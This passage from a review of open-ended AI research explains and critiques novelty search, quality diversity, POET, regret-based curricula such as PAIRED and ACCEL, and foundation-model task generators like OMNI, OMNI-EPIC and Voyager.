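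2. Compare this description with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates. Find the $k$ nearest and take the mean distance to them.
3. Let the candidates with the largest mean distance reproduce, with random changes.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its mean distance exceeds a threshold.
5. Repeat with the new candidates. Check whether any of them has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

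In symbols, the novelty of a candidate $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose that robots move along a corridor, that earlier ones stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres, and that $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at 4 metres scores $(1+2)/2=1.5$. One that stops at 20 metres scores $(10+17)/2=13.5$ and is much more likely to reproduce. Once several robots have stopped near 20 metres, doing so earns little, and the search moves on.

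Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15. They had the threshold fall by 5 percent if 2,500 candidates went by without an addition to the archive and rise by 20 percent if more than four were added during that time.

Novelty here means how far a behaviour is from earlier ones, not how hard it is to predict, as in the Hughes definition. If each new robot stopped a metre beyond the last, the robots would keep scoring well even though the pattern would be easy to predict.

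Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for new behaviours does not amount to trying everything, because many different neural networks lead a robot to the same spot, which leaves far fewer behaviours than networks. They also use NEAT, an established method that starts with small neural networks and evolves them by adding nodes and connections. The search therefore tends to find simple behaviours first and needs larger networks only when the simple ones no longer count as new.

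### The maze

The main experiment uses a simulated robot with six sensors that measure the distance to the walls and four that indicate the direction of the goal. The robot has 400 time steps to get within five units of the goal. On the medium map, dead ends lead close to the goal. On the hard map, to reach the goal the robot must first pass through places that score much lower than the dead ends.

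Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of NEAT with identical settings. The first rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal in straight-line distance, and the second rewarded them for stopping far from where other robots had stopped. The third chose parents at random, as a control. They ran each version 40 times on each map, with up to 250,000 robots per run. The table shows how many runs produced a successful robot, and includes a later test on the hard map with two outer walls removed.

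| Map | Reward for closeness | Reward for novelty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | none reported |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to solve the medium map, while the goal-directed version needed about 56,000. On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. NEAT already keeps its population varied, so a simple lack of variety doesn't explain the failure.

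I find nothing wrong with the comparison as far as it goes, but it compares novelty search with one particular score.

Straight-line distance ignores the walls. A score that measured distance along the corridors would have removed most of the deception, but its designer would have needed to know the way through the maze already. Lehman and Stanley argue that nobody has that kind of knowledge for ambitious goals.

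They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot whose only inputs were whether each foot touched the ground. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance-based search. This task is harder than the maze, but novelty was not wholly independent of the goal. Novelty search compared robots by their squared displacement from the start, recorded every second. Since most robots fall near the start, walking a long way is one of the surest ways to differ from the others.

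### How much depends on the description

The same point applies to the maze. Novelty search had no information about where the goal was, but Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped. A search that keeps sending robots to new places in an enclosed maze will probably reach every part of it eventually, including the goal.

In the test with the outer walls removed, the robots had too many places to go. They could wander off into empty space, each in a slightly different direction, and count as new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the goal-directed search's 2 of 100. Lehman and Stanley rightly point out that rewarding closeness to the goal didn't help either. Still, both methods can fail on the same problem, so a deceptive score alone is not enough reason to expect novelty search to work.

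They then tested other ways of describing the robot on the enclosed hard map. Recording 200 positions along its route, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, did not make the search significantly slower. When the program could distinguish only 16 squares of the maze, the search took about three times as long but still found solutions. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. This description can't distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the way out if both are the same distance from the goal.

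Novelty search therefore depends on whether the description distinguishes the useful stepping stones from everything else. A designer who does not know the stepping stones can only guess whether it does. The method still relies on human knowledge of the problem, but designers use that knowledge to choose the description instead of the score. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this in their 2008 paper, denying that novelty search is easier to set up and claiming only that it may find solutions that a search guided by a score would miss.

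### Minimal criteria and quality diversity

One way to stop the wandering is to add a minimal criterion for reproduction, like the one in Chromaria. In the maze without outer walls, for example, the program could reject every robot that stopped outside the maze and reward novelty among the rest. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) presents the minimal criterion as an alternative to the usual view of evolution as a competition for the highest fitness.

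Unlike a score, a minimal criterion gives no extra reward for exceeding it. It can still cause deception if it is so strict that it excludes stepping stones along with useless candidates, and it has no effect if it is too lax. POET later used a minimal criterion to reject training environments that were too easy or too hard.

Another weakness of novelty search is that it doesn't reward improvements to a solution it has already found. A robot that staggers to the goal and one that walks there smoothly score the same if they stop in the same place. Quality diversity methods look for many different solutions and try to make each one good of its kind. The best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

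MAP-Elites needs a score and a few features that describe behaviour. For a walking robot, the score could be speed, and the features could be the length of its steps and the height of its body. The program divides each feature's range into intervals, which gives a grid of cells, and places some random robots in the cells that match their behaviour. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the robot there, tests the copy, and finds the cell that matches the copy's behaviour. If that cell is empty, the program puts the copy there. If not, it keeps whichever is faster, the copy or the robot already in the cell. It repeats this process until it has used its allotted computing time.

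The result is an archive of the best robot found for each combination of features. A slow robot that crouches and takes tiny steps stays in the archive if no other robot of its type is faster, and its descendants may be fast robots of another type. Robots compete on speed only with others of their type, so the search doesn't discard a whole way of walking because it is slow.

MAP-Elites still requires choosing a description, and a long description needs far more cells than a short one. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and ten features give ten billion. Because the grid is finite, the search can run out of new cells to fill, after which it can only improve their contents. MAP-Elites is therefore a good way to find varied solutions, but it isn't an open-ended system. O'Reilly's *Open-endedness* similarly says that evolutionary algorithms in general, including those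 meant to be creative, "run out of steam pretty fast".

Novelty search in the maze has no such limit in theory, because a robot can always stop in a slightly different place. Lehman and Stanley admit that people would find these endless new robots underwhelming.

### Picbreeder and the stepping-stone argument

Picbreeder did not need a numerical description of novelty, because its visitors decided which pictures were worth keeping. Each picture came from a small neural network that took the position of a point and its distance from the centre and returned a colour. Visitors bred these networks for an average of just over 20 rounds before publishing a result.

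In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site with AI models as its users. They also analysed records of 9,758 pictures that people published on the original between 2008 and about 2016. In one line of descent, a face led to an eye, the eye to a frog, and the frog to a car.

Stanley, who helped create Picbreeder, and Lehman made such histories central to their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that nobody who wanted to breed a car would have started with a face, and that a program that scored pictures by their resemblance to a car would have thrown the face away. The face was available because an earlier visitor had liked it for its own sake. They conclude that the stepping stones to ambitious results are usually unrecognisable in advance. They put this as a paradox in their papers on novelty search: "To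 achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." They think the best policy is to collect interesting things without asking where they lead.

The histories show that unlikely routes exist, but Stanley and Lehman found them by starting from successes and looking back. To judge whether searching without a goal works better, we would also need to know how often visitors set out to breed a particular thing and succeeded, and how many promising pictures led nowhere. Picbreeder was not a search for novelty alone, because visitors who recognised a hint of an eye or a wheel worked to bring it out. That is a kind of goal, although they chose it themselves and could drop it at any time.

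Attempts to breed Picbreeder's pictures on purpose provide more direct evidence. Earle and colleagues report that evolution towards one of these pictures as a fixed target fails, even though people had already shown that the networks can produce it, and that adding quality diversity helps. Both results fit the stepping-stone argument. However, Earle and colleagues also report that gradient descent works well on a network with a predefined layout. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections together to reduce it.

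So the same target can be out of reach for one search method and easy for another. This weakens the stronger version of the argument, in which the goal itself misleads the search. It weakens the version about discovery less, because gradient descent needed a copy of the finished picture, and nobody had one before Picbreeder.

### From mazes to large models

The maze result gives no reason to think that language models would learn to predict text better if their training ignored prediction error. The successful robots on the hard map had networks with about 33 connections on average, which evolution altered by random mutation, while large AI models have billions of connections and train by gradient descent. The tasks also differ. A language model first trains to predict the next word from a fixed vocabulary, which is a form of pattern classification. Lehman and Stanley say novelty search may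 not suit pattern classification, because nothing like walls or physics limits the possible behaviours.

The result is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to do worse for a while before it can do better. Even there, it shows only that a sensible-looking score can be useless and that ignoring that score can help. It doesn't show how often this happens, and AlphaGo, which was trained to win, still found moves that surprised experts. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective, and suggest using novelty to find rough solutions and a score to refine them.

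The argument is perhaps strongest for choosing which AI methods to develop. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, note that for many years the AI community did not see the potential of deep neural networks. A research programme that funded only the methods with the best current scores might have dropped them. This is another success described in hindsight, but it concerns a search in which nobody can calculate a gradient or write down the finished result in advance.

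## How do systems that invent their own training tasks work?

Novelty search varied the robots but never the maze, so a robot that had reached the goal had nothing harder to attempt. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers built systems that produce new tasks along with the agents that learn from them. Those results are now dated, since the agents were small and most of their worlds were bare ground or a few walls. But later systems still use the same mechanisms, and it is easier to see in the early ones how they work and why they stop.

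### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known of these systems, a program from Uber's AI laboratory that keeps a list of pairs, each made up of a terrain and an agent learning to cross it. The agent is a simulated two-legged walker, seen from the side. A small neural network controls the motors in its hips and knees, using ten distance sensors and 14 measurements of the body's position and movement. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

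A short list of numbers describes each terrain: the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. A run begins with a single pair, flat ground and an untrained network. POET then repeats three operations:

1. **Making terrains.** At regular intervals, POET picks terrains whose walkers score at least 200 and makes 512 altered copies, for example with slightly wider gaps. Each copy starts with a clone of its parent's walker. POET discards a copy if that walker scores below 50, which suggests that the terrain is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. It ranks the rest by novelty and admits a few. Once the list is full, the oldest pairs make way for new ones.
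2. **Training.** Each walker practises on its own terrain. POET tries out 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored best.
3. **Transfer.** POET regularly tests the walkers on one another's terrains, both as they are and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET ranks new terrains by novelty much as novelty search does, using five nearest neighbours, but it measures the distance between the numbers that describe the terrains rather than between the agents' behaviours on them. Wang and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. In the appendix they rank the new terrains by novelty, but in the main text they say that the ones with the lowest scores go in first, which would favour difficulty over variety.

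The range from 50 to 300 is a minimal criterion, like the one in Chromaria. In an earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, a maze survived only if an agent could already solve it. POET is more lenient, since a walker that scores 50 on a new terrain is far from solving it but has made enough progress for further training to be worthwhile.

Transfer lets training on one task improve performance on another. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a new terrain with small stumps. The copy kept stumbling, but over several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. POET then tried this walker on the original flat ground, where it replaced the crouching one. After further training there, it scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 when Wang and colleagues gave it 3,000 more rounds without transfer.

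### Could the walkers have learned without POET?

Wang and colleagues took terrains that POET had made and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same training method. They ran the training five times on each of three terrains, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a terrain. The new walkers learned to approach an obstacle and stand still, since a fall loses 100 points and stopping loses none. The score was deceptive in the same way as the straight-line distance in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

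Wang and colleagues then tried a hand-made curriculum. A walker started on flat ground and moved through a series of terrains, each with some obstacles slightly larger than before, until it reached the target. It had to score 200 on each terrain before moving on. They graded each target by how many of three conditions it met: a maximum gap width of at least 6 units, a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, and roughness of at least 4.5. The curriculum often worked for targets that met one condition but failed on those that met two or three, all of which POET had solved.

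POET had solved all of them because Wang and colleagues picked the targets from its successes. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a problem that someone sets in advance, and this comparison didn't test it on such problems. The budget also favoured POET. Each attempt with the curriculum received as many training steps as POET had spent on the chain of terrains and walkers that led to the target. But POET was training up to 19 other pairs at the same time, with no way to tell in advance which would lead to a target. Each full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and an engineer with that much computing power could have tried many curricula. The experiment therefore shows that one simple curriculum falls short, but not that every planned curriculum would.

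The evidence for transfer is better, because it comes from comparing POET with and without transfer. Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer switched off. These runs still produced and solved terrains, but none that met all three conditions. Every ordinary run solved such terrains.

### What Enhanced POET changed

POET could measure a terrain's novelty only in terms of the obstacles its designers had listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a measure that needs no description of the terrain. Under this measure, a terrain is new in an important way if it changes which agents do well.

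The program tests all current and past walkers on a terrain and ranks them. Before ranking, it cuts off very low and very high scores, so that differences among hopeless walkers or among expert ones don't count. It then rescales the ranks to run from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. Suppose there are three walkers, and on flat ground the first does best and the third worst. The terrain's description is $(0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$. Slightly rougher ground that leaves the order unchanged gets the same description, so its distance from flat ground is zero, however different it looks. Now suppose that the third walker wastes energy on flat ground because it walks with one leg raised, but that the raised leg carries it over stumps. A terrain full of stumps might reverse the order, giving $(-0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5)$. The distance is then

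$$\sqrt{(0.5+0.5)^2+0^2+(-0.5-0.5)^2}\approx 1.41.$$

On the original type of terrain, this general measure needed about 82 percent more computation than the hand-made one to produce the same variety and difficulty, but it let Wang and colleagues use terrains that nobody knew how to describe. A small evolving network now generated the ground by turning each horizontal position into a height, much as Picbreeder's networks turned positions into colours. Early networks produced flat or sloping ground, but as they gained nodes and connections, they produced jagged landscapes that a list of gaps and stumps could not describe.

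Enhanced POET also made transfer stricter. In the original version, a visiting walker replaced the resident about half the time, often because of a lucky score. In Enhanced POET, a visitor had to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after the visitor trained for one step. Replacements fell to about 22 percent of attempts, and the program reached the same results with a fifth less computation.

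Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new terrains that some walker eventually solved, excluding any that were too easy or too hard for all the walkers so far. For the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. For Enhanced POET, it kept rising until the runs ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. The two versions used different algorithms and different ways of drawing terrains, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited set of obstacles.

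They also repeated the test of direct training, again on terrains POET had solved, with a second learning algorithm and a curriculum that gradually raised flat ground into the shape of the target. Both approaches solved some terrains from early in the runs but did significantly worse than POET on those from the middle and the end.

### Regret

The limits of 50 and 300 points suit one walker and one way of scoring, so someone would have to find new limits for any other task. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed unsupervised environment design, which does without such limits. A developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings to suit what the agent can currently do.

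Choosing them at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Choosing them to make the agent's score as low as possible has a different problem, because the surest way to do that is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, avoids both problems by training a second agent. The agent that the developer cares about is the protagonist, with policy $\pi^P$, and the second is the antagonist, with policy $\pi^A$. A third network, the adversary, builds the environment $\theta$. If $U^\theta(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ in that environment, the adversary tries to maximise

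$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi^P,\pi^A)=U^\theta(\pi^A)-U^\theta(\pi^P).$$

Regret strictly means the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. The antagonist stands in for the best possible agent, so the gap used in training is between its score and the protagonist's. The antagonist also trains to maximise this gap, while the protagonist trains to close it.

Here is an invented example in which a faster route to the goal earns a higher score:

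| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximises regret builds the short maze, whereas one that only minimised the protagonist's score would wall off the goal. Regret is zero in the empty room, where both agents succeed, and when the goal is walled off, because both fail. The short maze produces more regret than the long one because even a good agent needs time to get through a long maze, which lowers the score the protagonist misses out on. So the adversary tends to propose the easiest task that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist also scores 0.8 in the short maze, regret there is zero and the long maze becomes the better choice. This produces an automatic curriculum without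 any limits set by hand.

PAIRED is limited by the antagonist's skill. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet, the estimated regret is zero, just as for an impossible maze. The estimate can also mislead the adversary when luck affects the scores. Each agent tries the maze several times, and PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best, which Dennis and colleagues found gave a less noisy signal. Suppose that each agent has four tries, that each try succeeds by pure luck half the time, and that success scores 1 and failure 0. The antagonist will succeed at least once in 15 cases out of 16, so its best score will be about 0.94 on average, while the protagonist will average 0.5. The estimated regret will therefore average about 0.44, even though the agents are equally skilled.

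Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy minimizes its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which no side can improve its result, and the antagonist and the adversary jointly respond as well as they can. If success and failure are also clearly distinct, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the protagonist's policy will too. However, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several networks against one another may never reach an equilibrium.

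PAIRED helped in practice, but its agents still failed most trials in the hardest mazes. Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists in human-designed mazes they had never seen. In the two hardest, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 and 18 percent of trials. Agents whose adversary was trained only to lower their score managed 10 and 0 percent, and agents trained on random layouts never succeeded. A method with several adversaries and agents, included as the closest available approximation of POET, did no better than random layouts. But it lacked POET's limits on difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about POET itself.

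### Replaying and editing hard tasks

The adversary was the weak part of PAIRED. It learned slowly because it had to place dozens of walls before getting any feedback on the maze. Prioritised level replay, from 2021, replaces the adversary with random generation. It tests the agent on the random mazes and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In the version that Dennis's theory covers, the agent learns only from stored mazes, not from the new ones used for testing.

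Without an antagonist, the method has to estimate regret from the agent's own surprise. Many reinforcement learning agents forecast how much reward they will collect from each moment on. Let $\delta_k$ be the amount by which events at step $k$ turn out better than the forecast, with a negative value if they turn out worse. One common estimate starts by adding up the surprises from each step $t$ to the end of the attempt:

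$$A_t=\delta_t+w\,\delta_{t+1}+w^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The weight $w$, normally below one, makes later surprises count for less. The method then replaces every negative total with zero and averages over all steps. A maze scores close to zero if the agent always solves it as expected or fails as expected. It scores highly if the agent sometimes does much better than expected.

Random generation becomes inefficient as the agent improves, because few random mazes are hard in a useful way. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by bringing back POET's mutation. Its algorithm, ACCEL, can start with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored maze, ACCEL makes a few random edits, such as adding or removing a block, and tests the agent on the result. It keeps the edited maze if the estimated regret is high enough.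 This assumes that a small change to a maze usually changes the regret only a little, so mazes similar to a useful one are often useful too.

ACCEL's agents solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar test mazes, while agents trained with prioritised replay solved less than 80 percent. (Both figures are averages over the middle half of the results.) Parker-Holder and colleagues also ran ACCEL on POET's walking task. They report that it produced terrains about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05 percent as much simulated experience, on a single graphics chip. However, the two methods have different goals, since ACCEL trains one agent to handle every terrain, whereas POET trains many specialists and swaps them between terrains.

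ACCEL also gives no separate reward for novelty. Its mazes change because the agent masters the old ones, and the theory describes an equilibrium at which this could stop. Because the theory's guarantee applies at that equilibrium, reaching it is a fine goal for training a robust agent but an odd one for an open-ended system.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind applied automatic curricula to much richer tasks in its 2021 XLand project and in a second version, XLand2, which it used to train AdA in 2023. Each of AdA's 25 billion task variants combines a world's layout with the rules of a game to play there. DeepMind used prioritised replay to help choose among these variants.

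This number is a poor measure of variety. A grid with 35 squares, each with or without a wall, already allows 34 billion mazes, most of which would teach an agent the same few things. XLand2's tasks differ in more interesting ways, since a new game may require new behaviour even in a familiar world. Still, continued learning depends on how many different skills the tasks require.

Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AdA during training as artifacts and imagine an observer who tries to predict what the next version will be able to do. Later versions could handle an ever wider range of tasks held out from training, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries. These new abilities would surprise the observer, while the curriculum's ordering of tasks would make the progress easier to follow. AdA therefore counts as open-ended for as long as this continued.

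According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was not large enough. The time it took also depends on the hardware, since a faster computer could go through the same training sooner without making the system any more or less open-ended. A larger network will not help an agent that has run out of useful tasks, nor will better tasks help if the agent can't learn from them.

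### Choosing tasks by watching the agents

Regret reduces an agent's behavior to one number, which can hide useful information. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), a team of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft gains a clear advantage in numbers, then loses to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate is zero, the same as that of a team that doesn't know how to fight, although anyone watching the match would see that it had nearly won.

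Pantè and colleagues therefore used a foundation model that can process video to choose the tasks. After the agents train on a task, the model receives a recording of a match, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It names the next task, and a simple program matches its answer to a valid task. In the example above, the model kept the team on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80 percent.

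After 16 tasks, Pantè and colleagues tested the agents on three match-ups that had not appeared in training, giving each method the same amount of extra practice. The table gives the average share of matches won over five runs.

| How the agents trained first | 10 marines against 11 | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks chosen with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |
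| Tasks chosen from text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Tasks chosen at random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| No earlier training | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Prioritised replay, better of two versions | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The results strongly favour video in the second match-up, but in the other two, the margins of error for video and random choice overlap. Prioritised replay did worse than no curriculum, even though it works well in mazes. Pantè and colleagues found that it kept choosing similar tasks, and they cite 2024 research suggesting that estimates of regret can favour tasks that are too hard. One game is not enough to show that regret fails for teams in general. Agents without a curriculum beat the video method in two of the three match-ups when they used training settings found by exhaustive search, but that search took about 100 times as much practice for each match-up.

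"Open-ended" in the paper's title refers to training without a final task in mind. The model chose from at most 120 tasks (12 maps at ten levels of difficulty) and could not create others.

### When the tasks run out

All of these systems draw their tasks from a space that people defined in advance. In the original POET, the widest possible gap starts at 0.8 units and grows by 0.4 at a time, reaching its maximum of 10 after 23 increases. Stumps also reach their maximum after 23. The walker would be stuck long before that, because its body stays the same and it can jump only so far.

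Enhanced POET's networks can in principle generate terrain of any shape. But the terrain is still a line, the walker still has the same two legs, and the only task is still to reach the other end. Wang and colleagues expect that even this version will eventually run out of new terrain that the walker can physically cross. They attribute this limit to the simulated world rather than to the algorithm, which they call "arguably unbounded". That is a fair reading of the design, but no experiment can confirm it in a world with a limited supply of new challenges. In 2019 they had already suggested letting the body and the reward evolve along with the terrain.

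A learned world model would remove the need to define the space of tasks by hand. It is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see next from what it has seen so far and what it does. It can learn from its training data how streets, forests or kitchens look and behave, whereas a simulator contains only the objects and rules that programmers put into it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds on request, and the agent SIMA 2 practises in them. A system like POET could then start a task from a sentence written by a language model instead of a list of gap widths. Enhanced POET's measure of novelty would still work, because it needs only the agents' scores.

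The scores are harder to get. POET's simulator tracks where the walker is and whether it has fallen, but a generated world has no built-in score. An agent that rates its own performance, as SIMA 2 does, can learn the wrong behaviour from a mistake in the rating or in the world itself. If the model lets an agent walk across a gap it should fall into, the agent will learn to walk across gaps. At launch, Genie 3's worlds also didn't last long enough for hour-long tasks.

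World models will probably raise the limit considerably but not remove it. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data eventually stops being novel, and this applies to world models as much as to text models unless new data keep coming in. They also give two causes for AdA's plateau, and richer worlds address only one of them. The agent still needs a network large enough to keep learning from those worlds.

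## What did foundation models add?

A richer space of tasks helps little if most of them are dull. An agent in a simulated kitchen could spend forever learning to lay out the silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and the agent can learn it, so a program that chose tasks by measuring novelty or learning would have no reason to move on. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give this example in *OMNI* and call the inability to measure which tasks are interesting the "Achilles Heel" of open-endedness research.

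The earlier systems all relied on formulas that could reward trivial variations. Novelty search could go on collecting slightly different robots, and regret rewards any maze in which the agent could do better, including one almost identical to the last. The general problem, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Instead of writing another formula, Zhang and colleagues proposed asking a foundation model what people would find interesting. They call a model used this way a model of interestingness.

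### Filtering out the boring tasks

OMNI starts with learning progress, which is how fast the agent's success rate on a task is changing. It tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages of its success, one lagging behind the other. A gap between them means the agent's ability is changing. OMNI favours tasks with a large gap in either direction, since a falling success rate suggests the agent is forgetting. It gives extra weight to changes at low success rates, where the agent has more to learn.

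A language model then reads a description of the environment, a list of tasks that the agent already does well, and some examples of how to choose. It labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. If $s_i$ is the sampling rate that learning progress gives to task $i$, the chance of training on that task next is

$$P(i)=\frac{m_i s_i}{\sum_j m_j s_j},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. Suppose that 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same learning progress. Without the labels, the boring tasks would take up 86 percent of the training. With them, they take up 0.6 percent.

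Zhang and colleagues used the same mix of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They counted 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, to represent everything far beyond its ability. The table gives the median of ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 percent of the time.

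| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | Interesting and boring tasks learned | Average success on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 of 15 | 4 of 105 | 3% |
| Learning progress | 9 of 15 | 55 of 105 | 42% |
| Learning progress and interestingness | 14 of 15 | 82 of 105 | 56% |

OMNI's agents learned more of the boring tasks too, although they rarely trained on them. This is probably because collecting five pieces of wood takes the same skills as collecting one. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agents learned 8 tasks with OMNI, 4 with learning progress alone and 1 with random choice.

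The results hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model's labels with their own, so the model's labels must have been nearly as useful. However, the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and the prompt showed the model how to choose. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise repetition, including, in a separate test, tasks that only combine or rename others, but it doesn't show that a model can spot a promising direction that people have overlooked.

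OMNI also includes an experiment in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the tests for completing them. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when it used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks and none when it chose among them at random. But the random tasks were chains of up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, while GPT-4 proposed tasks like picking up a knife. The result therefore mainly shows that GPT-4 suggests tasks a beginner can do, and is weaker evidence about interestingness than it seems.

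Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method too. If someone trained a task generator to get favourable ratings from the model of interestingness, it might learn to produce tasks that only seem interesting. They suggest correcting the model regularly with new human judgements.

### Writing new worlds as code

OMNI could choose among tasks but could not build a new world for them. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds as Python code. Their system starts with three short task descriptions and repeats these steps:

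1. Pick a past task at random from the archive and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including some that the agents failed to learn.
2. Have a language model read these and describe a new task in plain English.
3. Have a language model write code that places the objects, moves them, rewards the agent and decides when an attempt ends. If the code crashes, the model sees the error message and can try again, up to five times.
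4. Ask a language model whether the new task is interesting compared with the most similar ones in the archive. If not, discard it.
5. Train an agent on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from a copy of the agent that learned the most similar task.
6. Check for success with a separate piece of code, also written by a language model. If the agent failed, change the environment and train again. After a set number of failures, store the task in the archive as a failure.

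In one OMNI-EPIC run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. OMNI-EPIC then proposed a bridge with both, which an agent also learned to cross. When an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the later platform tasks left out the boxes. POET also built new tasks on what its walkers could do, but it could only change the terrain. OMNI-EPIC added buttons, levers and moving obstacles that appeared in none of its three starting tasks.

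Faldor and colleagues compared the system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without any request or check for interestingness. They turned each task's text into a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into squares, and counted how many squares each version filled. The full system filled significantly more than either reduced version, so both parts seem to add variety. The researchers trained no agents in these runs and assumed that every task was learnable. They also ran each version only three times. Even if every run of the full system beat every run of a reduced version, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

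The other measure counts tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system made them, that some agent solved, and that a foundation model rated as interesting. The full system did better on this measure too, over five runs with real training. But the version without interestingness never filtered its tasks through a foundation model, so a score that includes a foundation model's rating puts it at a disadvantage. The map is fairer evidence on this point because it does not depend on that rating.

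The system generates varied tasks more reliably than it judges success. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the success-checking code 72.7 percent of the time. If the code marks a failed task as a success, the archive would list that task as something to build on, which can affect later tasks.

Python can in principle describe any world that a computer can simulate. But in these experiments the code had to work within one physics simulator, and the agent was always a robot modelled on R2-D2 with six possible actions. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting the system modify the simulator or write its own.

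### From Voyager to OpenKAGE

A language model can also act in a world directly, by writing programs that control a character. *Voyager* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, which plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. It has three parts:

- **Task proposer.** GPT-4 receives the character's situation and progress and suggests what to try next.
- **Code writer.** GPT-4 writes a program for the task, runs it in the game, and revises it according to the result until a check by GPT-4 finds that the task is complete.
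- **Skill library.** Voyager stores each working program. When a new task comes up, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it, and the system uses this, together with feedback from the game, to look up relevant programs.

Voyager's library of programs serves as the archive. For example, a program for mining iron can call a stored program for making a pickaxe in a single line. Voyager accumulates skills this way without changing the language model.

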